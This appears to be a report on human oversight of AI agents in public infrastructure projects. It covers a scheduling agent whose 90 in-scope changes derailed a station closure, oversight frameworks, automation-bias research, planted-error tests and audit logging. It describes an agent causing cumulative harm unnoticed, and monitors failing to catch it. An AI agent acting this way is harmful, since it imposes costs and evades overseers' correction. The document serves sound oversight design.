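Approval also needs a reviewer who could recognise an error. A planner can see from the schedule that two crews need the same crane, but cannot tell from it that a forecast delay of nine months should have been three months. Requiring the planner to sign off the forecast would therefore not catch that error. It would be better to have someone make their own estimate before they see the forecast, then explain any large difference. Reviewers may still miss errors they are able to recognise, so a programme has to test how often they catch them.

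If nobody can check a decision in time and nobody can reverse it afterwards, the project should not automate it unless waiting is clearly more dangerous. The table applies the criteria to some typical decisions.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a paint delivery by a day | On the loop, within a weekly cap | Small and easy to reverse |
| Accept a £200,000 design change | In the loop | Expensive to undo, and an engineer can check it |
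| Stop digging when the ground moves | The system stops the work, and a person approves the restart | Safety depends on speed |
| Set an opening date | A person decides, with a forecast as one of several inputs | A reviewer could not tell whether the forecast was wrong |
| Choose which homes to buy compulsorily | No automation | Serious effect on people's rights |

### A matrix built around human rights

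*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the UK privacy and free speech campaigners Open Rights Group, offers a simpler way to decide where AI belongs. Its matrix sorts tasks by variability (how much their demands change from one occasion to the next) and by whether an error could interfere with human rights.

| | An error could interfere with human rights | An error probably would not, and people could ordinarily reverse any interference |
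|---|---|---|
| Varied, non-routine task | Unsuitable for AI | Possibly suitable, though errors may be frequent |
| Routine, standardised task | Feasible, but perhaps still unsuitable | Suitable |

He rejects AI for varied tasks that affect rights because unusual cases are common and errors may be frequent and hard to detect. Catching those errors could also take enough human work to cancel any saving.

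In his view, the most complex cases are routine tasks that affect people's rights. Because the system will usually be right, reviewers may stop expecting errors and miss the rare one that harms somebody. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it leaves out, despite other evidence that should raise doubt.

The matrix helps identify project decisions that affect the public, such as moving tenants out of a building or closing the only step-free entrance to a station. Most other project decisions fall in the right-hand column, where Mackenzie-Gray Scott is fairly relaxed about AI. The station agent's changes would fall there too, because moving a crew by a day is routine and normally interferes with nobody's rights. The matrix would therefore have given no warning of the £1.8m loss. It does not measure money, delay or the effect of a system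 repeating a task 90 times.

This is a minor criticism, since the tool is meant for public services and human rights, but a project that uses it needs to add the size of the commitment and the cost of reversing it. Projects should also be careful with his suggestion that varied, low-risk tasks could be used to test or improve a system. On a £900m programme, taxpayers would pay for the agent's mistakes while it improved, so the team should run such trials on a copy of the schedule.

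### What Australia asks of agencies that use agents

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is the closest of the available standards to a specification for the station agent. Agencies that follow it must keep a human in the loop or on the loop. The notes on this criterion suggest that people review the work at key stages and be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

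The Digital Transformation Agency's design rules separate what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must set out the order of an agent's tasks and which tasks depend on others, limit the agent to the information and tools it needs, and build in fail-safes. Examples of fail-safes in the notes include automatic rollback to an earlier state and kill switches, which halt an agent at once.

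Agencies are advised, but not required, to maintain approvals for an agent's use of "high-impact tools", provide for escalation and human review at each decision point, and build the constraints into the agent's logic so that it cannot bypass an approval. A programme would have to decide for itself which tools are high-impact. The function that the station agent uses to send instructions to contractors is surely one of them.

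This ranking is a little surprising, because the Digital Transformation Agency itself warns that a lack of clear decision points and approvals increases the risk of "cascading errors". The station's 90 changes illustrate that risk. Yet an agency could meet the required criteria without an approval step if someone was watching the agent. The choice may be deliberate, since an agent that waits for approval at every step loses much of its value, but it makes the quality of the monitoring very important.

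The addendum makes continuous monitoring compulsory. The notes suggest checking that an agent stays within its permitted scope and following the sequence of its actions. At the station, only following the sequence would have helped, because the agent never exceeded its scope. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends a "control tower", a central place where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose.

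When an agency retires an agent, it must securely shut down the agent's processes and remove or repurpose its memory, tools and logs. A project should copy the logs into its own records first, since the SRO may still need them.

In all these rules, "must" means only that an agency has to satisfy the criterion to meet the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency treats the explanatory notes as optional unless it specifies otherwise, so an agency could argue that it had met the criterion on fail-safes without installing a kill switch. The technical standard also leaves project management methods to other frameworks, so it does not specify when a project board should review an agent.

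### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Suppliers can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the buyer to put in place.

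The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They also need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule applies only to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Even there, the law may allow exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

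The safe state for a scheduling agent is not obvious. If someone stops the agent after it has rescheduled a crane but not the crew that needs it, the schedule is worse than before. The programme could restore the last schedule the planner approved, but someone must also tell the contractors which instructions still stand.

Most project tools fall outside Article 14 because they don't meet the Act's definition of high-risk. A system can be high-risk through its connection to a product, such as machinery, that is covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system in one of those areas is high-risk only if its use matches a purpose on the list.

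Critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas, but only safety components count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, which is high-risk because it helps prevent a collapse. Tools that predict when a gas pipeline needs maintenance or forecast electricity demand are not high-risk, because they have no direct safety function. A forecast of when a new bridge will open is even less like a safety component.

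Employment is another of the eight areas, and it is closer to what the station agent does. The European Commission treats a scheduler as high-risk if it allocates shifts according to workers' punctuality, ratings and record of accepting work. Software that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to a problem is outside the category because it does not evaluate workers. The station agent moves crews to avoid clashes, so it is probably outside too. But an update that let it give the best shifts to people with good attendance records could make it high-risk, even if the programme bought nothing new. The Commission's page on infrastructure still describes its classification guidelines as a draft, so these boundaries may change.

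The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Many projects starting now in EU countries will still be running then, so their contracts should say who will pay for any redesign.

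The Act does not normally apply to a UK department's use of AI on a UK project. The department's contract could still include Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do, which would give the supplier clearer requirements than a general promise of "human oversight".

### The Project Management Institute's standard

The Project Management Institute, a professional body, published a standard for using AI in projects in 2026. Walch (2026), one of the institute's directors, describes its approach in *The New AI Standard*. She criticises the common habit of checking an AI output only before sharing it or when it looks questionable. She wants project teams to set points where human judgement is compulsory, specify where uncertain or incomplete outputs should go, and state who is accountable for decisions informed by AI. Her criticism applies well to the station agent, because none of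 its 90 changes looked questionable.

The standard has eight principles, including risk, data quality, and ethics and professional responsibility. Its five areas of practice include defining the scope for AI and designing systems for reliability. It does not depend on any particular technology, which should help it last. But a planner still has to work out where the compulsory points belong, and the five criteria help more with that than the principles do.

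| Source | Who it applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Australian addendum | Australian government agencies using agents | Guidance, with some criteria that agencies must satisfy to meet the standard |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Mainly suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Project Management Institute standard | Project professionals in any country | Advice, unless an employer or contract makes it compulsory |

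None of the three places a legal duty on the station's SRO, so the programme has to make its own rules binding through the supplier's contract and the permissions on the agent's account.

### Why approval at one point in time fits agents badly

Public bodies usually check a new digital system before it goes live. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined whether this approach would work for AI agents. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). The officials had volunteered while taking a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

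The officials described specialist units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams went to these units for changes such as starting a project, using a new kind of data, moving from a trial to a prototype or adding a feature. Checking generally stopped after approval. Only one official knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI specifically.

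Relations between the two sides were often adversarial. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", or cutting back a project before showing it to the specialists. Staff outside the digital units tended to have few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they saw overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden. Projects went better when specialists joined the project team or when AI experts from different units formed informal networks.

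An agent fits this pattern badly because it produces new events all day. Schmitz and colleagues argue that referring them all to a separate unit would take far too many resources, because communication between the two sides already takes too many. They conclude that the staff who use an agent must do more of the oversight, using controls described in terms they understand. They would also keep some central oversight, because working with the agent may influence those staff's judgement.

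The station example shows another reason. Suppose a specialist unit had approved the agent in January after a thorough review. During the three weeks of harmful changes, the programme used no new kind of data, entered no new stage and added no feature, so nothing would have triggered another review. The closure would still have failed even if the unit had followed its procedure.

The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it interviewed only six volunteers from one country, most of whom probably knew the interviewer from the course. Its conclusions about agents are also largely predictions, since the interviews asked officials what they thought would have to change for agents. These predictions are still plausible, because the problem follows from how often an agent acts and would arise in any organisation that reviews systems only when they change.

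### Eight hours of review and £1m a week

Reviewing the planner's 80 proposals a week takes eight hours at six minutes each. Six minutes is enough to read a proposal and look at the part of the schedule it affects, but not to do the fuller 15-minute check.

The agent's other 40 changes take none of the planner's time, but at up to £25,000 each, they can still commit £1m a week. Lowering the limit would be a clumsy remedy. Keeping 40 changes within £250,000 a week would require a limit of £6,250, which would send many harmless changes to the planner. Even that limit would no longer guarantee the £250,000 total if the agent began to issue 80 small changes a week instead of 40.

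Four controls would deal with the total more directly. To compare them, suppose the 90 harmful changes came evenly over 15 working days, at six a day, and each cost £20,000 and used a fifth of a day. Suppose also that the work before the closure began with ten spare days. The 90 changes then used 18 days, so the work finished eight days late.

| Control, used alone | When it stops the agent | Harmful changes already made | Money already committed |
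|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cap of £250,000 on work needed for the closure | Wednesday of the first week | 12 | £240,000 |
| List of protected dates and the work they depend on | Before the first harmful change | 0 | £0 |
| Check for linked changes, set to stop at half the spare time | Friday of the first week | 25 | £500,000 |
| Named person who reads the weekly total and can halt the agent | End of Friday of the first week | 30 | £600,000 |

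The cap works only if it stays in force until someone finds out why the agent reached it. If the agent restarted each Monday, it would make 36 harmful changes over the three weeks and commit £720,000. The cap also measures only money, so it would not catch a £500 change that used up a whole spare day.

The list of protected dates prevents the entire £1.8m loss, but only if it includes the work that has to finish before the closure. The agent never moved the closure itself, so a list of only the closure dates would have blocked nothing. Somebody therefore has to update the list whenever the schedule changes.

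Protection also leaves the planner with clashes that the agent can no longer resolve. If the agent sent each blocked change to the planner as a proposal, they would receive 110 proposals a week instead of 80, and reviewing them would take 11 hours. A short daily report of unresolved clashes would be easier to handle.

The check for linked changes recalculates the finish date of the preparatory work before the agent issues each change. Of the four checks, only this one directly measures whether the closure is still possible. The threshold matters because a check triggered only when all the spare time had gone would allow 50 changes and cost £1m. In real schedules, some tasks run in parallel, so the software has to recalculate the whole sequence instead of adding up the delays.

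The named person, here the system owner, is the last safeguard. They need the weekly total or an alert from another control to know when to act. Stopping the agent prevents further changes but does not bring back a crew that has already moved.

The programme should use all four safeguards, since they fail in different ways. The list of protected dates is the main one, and the other three limit the damage if someone has left a task off it.

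### The case against more checkpoints

The obvious reaction to a failure like this one is to make the planner approve every change. That would raise the planner's load to 120 changes a week, which would take 12 hours at six minutes each. At £50 an hour, this would cost £600 a week, which is trivial for a £900m programme.

Delay could cost far more. A change meant to avoid a clash this afternoon is useless if the planner doesn't approve it until tomorrow. If 20 of the 40 small changes each week were approved too late, and each left a crew idle at a cost of £3,000, the programme would lose £60,000 a week. After 30 weeks, the delays would have cost as much as the original failure. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues more generally that any calculation of AI's savings has to include human review, and that the result may be a new form of inefficiency.

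Requiring more approvals can also make each one worse. A planner who has approved 300 sensible changes has little reason to read the next one closely, especially with 40 more waiting. An approval given without close reading is arguably worse than none, because it puts the planner's name on a decision the planner did not really make. The German interviews also suggest that teams that expect a hostile review may leave things out of their proposals, so adding reviews may mean reviewers learn less.

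These are good arguments against checking everything equally, but they don't justify removing checks altogether. Article 14 ties oversight to risk, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) likewise recognised, when announcing its addendum, that different uses need different levels of control. The planner could use the same eight hours better by spending three minutes on each of the 60 proposals that are easiest to reverse and 15 minutes on each of the other 20.

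This approach fails if people misjudge the risk beforehand. On the station programme, all 90 harmful changes were in the group that everyone considered safe. The people running the programme therefore need to judge a change by its effect on the closure as well as its cost, and to keep checking a few of the changes they believe are harmless.

Reviewing a random four of the 40 small changes each week, at 15 minutes each, would take an hour. Thirty of the 40 affected the closure, so the sample would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those. But the reviewer would have seen a sensible change costing £20,000, and would have recognised the danger only by asking how much spare time was left before the closure.

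## Testing whether human oversight works

Human approval protects a project only if the approver notices when the AI system is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people mostly cannot do this. He collected 41 laws, court rulings, guidance papers and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He then compared each approach with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

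A ban on fully automated decisions is the weakest approach, because a token signature satisfies it. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they usually don't. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail before trial. Police in London instead trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Meaningful involvement normally requires a reviewer who understands the system, but in the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more.

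Human oversight is difficult partly because a department adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

He also argues that these policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a poor tool and shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the person using it. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief later did the same. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but here a written policy puts someone in position to take the blame before anything goes wrong.

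Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular output. His argument therefore applies to the station's planner, who approves or rejects 80 proposals a week, but not to a spending cap or a list of protected dates, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### What a department should have to prove

Green wants departments to justify an algorithm before they use it, at least for high-stakes decisions. He does not reject algorithms or want to remove humans from the process.

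The department would first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision, which depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has done well in rigorous tests, it can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. Most other cases call for experiments with people using the tool, first with members of the public, because that is quick, and then with practitioners. The department should go ahead only if the tool improves people's decisions and they can oversee it as expected. It would then publish the report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve.

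Green found no policy at the time that required testing the person and the algorithm together before launch. The evaluation section of the Australian Government's rules for agents requires agencies to test an agent's robustness and its use of tools, memory and its surroundings, and suggests comparing its results with known correct answers. None of these criteria covers the person who is supposed to step in when the agent goes wrong.

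Requiring public approval would be disproportionate for most project tools. A programme can't hold a consultation every time it buys scheduling software, and Green's examples are mostly decisions about individuals, such as whom to detain or which family to investigate. The SRO or the project board could judge the evidence instead, though that would give up the democratic part of his plan. The burden of proof is still worth keeping, because the research below shows that reviewers do well in some settings and badly in others.

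### Evidence from officials and experts

Automation bias can lead a planner to make an error of omission, such as overlooking a crane clash that the agent failed to report. It can also lead to an error of commission, such as approving a steel delivery that the agent proposed for a day when the site is closed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more likely to accept a low prediction from either source when the teacher belonged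 to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

The civil servants did not show it. The researchers suspect that they were alert because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who claimed childcare benefits. The result is encouraging, but the study compared deference to a machine with deference to an expert, and people may trust both too much.

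In another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who work this way will catch a bad recommendation only if it looks wrong to them. Similarly, a planner who already believes that a certain contractor is always late would accept a mistaken prediction that the contractor will miss a deadline.

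Perhaps the best evidence against Green's view comes from a real failure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases. Green acknowledges this evidence. However, the staff had other information about each family, and someone reviewing a forecast of a nine-month delay may not have similar information about the project.

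Expertise and incentives seem to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the subject and an incentive to hurry. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks like those in their own work. The few studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

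Wrong AI advice can lead even experts to abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the advice, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a key threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in the other 38. The paper reports those 38 as a rate of about 7 per cent, which understates the danger of wrong advice because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

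These results apply best to a planner looking for crane clashes, a familiar task with the evidence on the screen. They are less reassuring about forecasts, since most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, according to the 2025 survey. None of the experiments in this section tested project professionals, so a programme can only extrapolate from the most similar experiment.

### When professionals oversee a biased system

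*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* gives less reason for confidence. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

The researchers began by asking 528 members of the public to do two tasks. One was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. The other was to invest a loan that tripled in value and choose how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men.

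Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring staff or lending money. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

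Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality, and a person can override a fair recommendation to suit such a preference. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

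The Commission's two summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they followed both versions equally. Both summaries can be true if overseers rarely followed either version. In that case, their inability or unwillingness to separate good advice from bad was a bigger problem than their obedience to the AI.

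Choosing between bids is the project decision most like the one in the study, because evaluators also compare scored candidates and may favour a firm they know. The professionals in the study had only a few euros at stake and could not look beyond the few facts on the screen, whereas a bid evaluator can call a referee. The finding applies less well to scheduling, where the planner probably cares little which crew moves. As a precaution, a procurement team could still record each evaluator's scores before showing them the AI's.

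### Checking text that a language model wrote

A page of text can contain dozens of claims, and the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. The researchers designed one task, a business recommendation based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, so that the model would probably get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

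These consultants are the nearest match to project professionals, and the task resembled part of a business case. Today's models might well solve that problem, but the drop in accuracy is still relevant because skilled people accepted a fluent wrong answer to a question that most of their colleagues could answer unaided.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a smaller trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, while the others scored about 85 per cent. Training had not protected them from the errors, although the sample was small and the trial had no untrained comparison group.

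Evidence about near-misses at work is seldom numerical. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in governing or using AI in the UK public sector, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. One participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker noticed because she read it, and the participant thought the person being assessed might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

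Human oversight worked in this case, though this is a single second-hand account. The social worker had probably done the assessment herself or knew the case, so she could see that the summary was wrong. An SRO who reads an AI summary of a 200-page ground survey has no such knowledge to check it against. Lyu and colleagues also found that councils paid little attention to near-misses when they measured their use of AI. If nobody records the errors that staff catch, a department cannot estimate how many they miss.

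### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The planner might read more closely if named as the person who must explain each approval. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in 2000 with people who monitored a simulated flight task using an automated aid. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit.

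A manager who asks the planner every Friday why 12 proposals are still waiting makes the planner accountable for speed. The planner has a reason to check proposals if the manager instead picks three approvals and asks what the planner checked.

An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) suggests that the appointment alone may not be enough. They put professional airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. The pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

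The evidence is old and comes from short sessions in which people watched instruments. A planner who reads the agent's proposals for two years has much more time to get bored. Accountability could even make reviews worse, since a planner who expects blame may find it safer to agree with the agent than to defend a rejection. Letting planners reject proposals without penalty and asking them for reasons for approvals as well as rejections should reduce that risk. A programme that relies on accountability to keep reviewers careful should measure whether it has that effect.

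### Planting errors in the reviewer's queue

Airport security staff face a similar problem, because real weapons are rare and a screener who has stopped looking can go unnoticed for months. Some airports use software that adds images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags and counts how many the screeners catch. The station programme could do the same with the planner's proposals:

1. Ask someone other than the planner, and not the supplier, to write 20 wrong proposals in the agent's usual form. A second planner confirms that each one is wrong and that the information available to a reviewer would show it.
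2. Put four a week into the real queue for five weeks. Tag them in a field the planner can't see, so that the software discards them after the decision and no contractor ever receives one.
3. Tell the planner that test errors will appear, but not when, and show the planner each result afterwards.
4. For every proposal, real or planted, record the decision, the reason and the time spent.
5. Calculate the share of planted errors that the planner caught, both overall and for each kind of error.
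6. Repeat the test with new errors after each change of model, and when the reviewer or the workload changes.

The planted errors should copy mistakes the agent has really made, and some should be omissions, such as a proposal that leaves out a condition from the site report. Twenty obvious clashes would make oversight look more effective than it is. Planting also makes errors more common than usual, which may make the planner more alert, so the test probably slightly overstates how well the planner catches errors in normal work.

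Suppose the planner catches 14 of the 20 errors, or 70 per cent. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 48 to 85 per cent. The planner may therefore miss anywhere from about one error in seven to about half.

If the agent recommends 320 changes in a four-week month and 5 per cent of them are wrong, it makes 16 wrong recommendations that month.

| Planner's true catch rate | Errors caught per month | Errors passed per month |
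|---|---|---|
| 48% | about 8 | about 8 |
| 70% | about 11 | about 5 |
| 85% | about 14 | about 2 |

The agent sends changes that cost £25,000 or more to the planner. Five wrong approvals a month would therefore commit at least £125,000, and eight would commit at least £200,000.

The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, but the programme can estimate the real one. If the planner rejected 11 genuine errors in a month and catches 70 per cent of errors, the agent probably made about 16 (11 divided by 0.7). This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A second planner could check the estimate by reviewing a random sample of approved proposals in detail.

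The SRO should choose the pass mark before the test starts. If the programme can tolerate three missed errors out of 16, the planner has to catch at least 13, or about 81 per cent. A score of 14 out of 20 does not show that the planner can do this. The planner would have to catch all 20 errors for the bottom of the interval to be above 81 per cent. A test of this size can reveal very poor oversight in five weeks, but it can rarely prove that oversight is good.

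With 100 planted errors, the interval for a 70 per cent score would narrow to between 60 and 78 per cent. Planting that many at four a week takes almost six months, and the supplier may change the model in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to start with 20 and keep adding results for as long as the model and the reviewer stay the same.

Small samples also make it hard to compare one test with the next. If the planner catches 14 errors before an update and 11 after it, chance could easily explain the fall. A drop to about six would be fairly convincing evidence of a real change. The programme may learn more from the kinds of error the planner catches than from the total. A planner who used to catch omissions and now misses all of them has probably met a new style of mistake, even if the overall score has barely changed.

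If the result is poor, the programme should change the arrangement, since telling the planner to concentrate harder seldom works for long. The planner may need more time per proposal, or a screen that shows the site report beside the proposed change. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and the programme could try this on half of the planted errors. If nothing helps, the agent should no longer be allowed to make that kind of proposal. Green's point about blame also applies here, since a programme that never tested whether the planner could catch these errors has little justification for disciplining the planner for missing one.

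### Why a low override rate proves little

Many projects track their override rate, which is how often staff reject an AI system's advice, because the software records it automatically. The rate is easy to misread. Both programmes below have an override rate of about 1 per cent.

| | Good tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per month | 320 | 320 |
| Wrong proposals | 4 | 30 |
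| Wrong proposals rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 27 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | about 15 | about 2 |

Only the last row would show the difference while the programme was running, because nobody would yet know how many of the real proposals were wrong. A supplier could cite the override rate as proof of accuracy in either case.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The agent may be making bad proposals, or the planner may dislike it and reject sound ones. Someone should review a sample of the rejections too. Some official guidance, including a 2020 paper from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that Green surveyed, warns that a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. That is a fair warning against rubber-stamping, but setting a target for overrides would be a mistake because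 a reviewer could meet it by rejecting good proposals at random.

Time per item helps explain the other figures. The planner has about six minutes for each proposal. If the log shows that the planner approved half of them in under 20 seconds, they cannot have compared those proposals with the schedule. Long times are weaker evidence of checking, because the planner may have left a proposal open while doing something else.

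### Testing someone who watches a system act

Even a perfect score for the planner would not have saved the closure at the station, because the harm came from many small changes that the planner never reviewed. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes a similar problem in an imaginary city where an AI system runs traffic, energy and policing. No single decision is clearly wrong, but together the decisions concentrate resources in districts that already do well. Santoro, a professor of management, thinks review at the end of the process comes too late, and wants officials to set limits, before the system starts, on what it may pursue.

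The station's protected dates and weekly cap are limits of this kind, but someone still has to notice if they fail. The system owner, who can halt the agent, should be tested with a drill rather than planted proposals. A tester would replay the harmful changes on a copy of the schedule, at six a day, and measure how long the owner takes to notice and stop the agent.

In the real programme, each day of delay would have committed another £120,000, so an owner who stopped the agent on Wednesday evening instead of Friday evening would have saved £240,000. The drill should also cover a weekend or the owner's holiday, with the deputy in charge, and end with the deputy switching off the test copy of the agent. A deputy who has never used the control may discover that their account lacks permission.

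## Tracing a decision and answering for a failure

The programme can delete the test schedule and start again after a drill, but after a real failure the SRO has to explain to a committee what the agent did and whose choices allowed it. An investigator can interview the planner and the project director. But nobody watched the agent make its 90 changes, so the investigator can learn about those only from records that someone arranged beforehand to keep.

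### What to record before anything goes wrong

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that buyers require a log of an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasons and model version, and of which person or part of the system took each action. An agent often splits a task into steps and writes its own prompt for each, so the Digital Transformation Agency also recommends recording those prompts. The table applies these recommendations to one of the station agent's changes, and adds permissions and human review.

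| Record | Entry for one change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tuesday's site report and the schedule, as the agent read them | What information did the agent have? |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Would today's version do the same? |
| Instructions | The goal and rules, as worded that day | What had people asked it to do? |
| Memory | Notes the agent had kept from earlier work | Did an earlier change affect this one? |
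| Permissions | May issue changes under £25,000 and edit the preparatory work | What could it do without asking? |
| Output and action | Crane moved to Thursday, instruction sent at 9.14, cost £20,000 | What did it do, and what followed? |
| Review | None, or the reviewer's name, decision, reason and time spent | Could a person have stopped it? |

The programme should store copies of the inputs, not links to them. If someone corrects Tuesday's site report on Wednesday, a link will show the investigator the corrected version, which the agent never read. Storing copies need not cost much. At 120 changes a week, three years of work produces 18,720 records, which at two megabytes each would fit on a cheap memory stick. The log should be kept where neither the agent nor the supplier can edit it.

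The programme should also record people's decisions about the agent, including who wrote its goal, who gave it access to the schedule and who approved the £25,000 limit. Each record should include the date, the person's reasons and the advice they received. Projects may easily neglect these records, because software can log an agent's actions automatically but a person has to write down why they agreed to something.

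A log that nobody monitors can be expensive to search later. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, has been searching about 50 petabytes of stored data for cases where its agents did something nobody intended. The search costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A station programme has far less data, but it would still help to give each change a number that also appears on the contractor's instruction and the invoice.

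### Why the same inputs may not give the same result

An investigator can rerun a hand-coded system on the old data and get the same result, but an adaptive system may behave differently for several reasons.

The supplier may have updated the model. If the programme recorded only the product's name, the investigator may test a version that did not exist when the closure failed. The data may also have drifted, so that the site reports gradually became different from those the agent handled well in testing. For example, a new contractor might write "complete" when the steel has arrived but nobody has fixed it in place. The agent would then make more errors even though nobody had changed it.

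Memory makes decisions harder to trace mainly when the system is an agent. Suppose the station agent noted in the first week that a certain crew was usually free on Thursdays, and relied on this note to choose that crew in the third week. The third week's site reports would not explain the choice. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies make an agent's memory auditable and decide how long to keep it, but also that they remove outdated information. A programme that follows this advice should archive each old note before removing it from the agent's memory.

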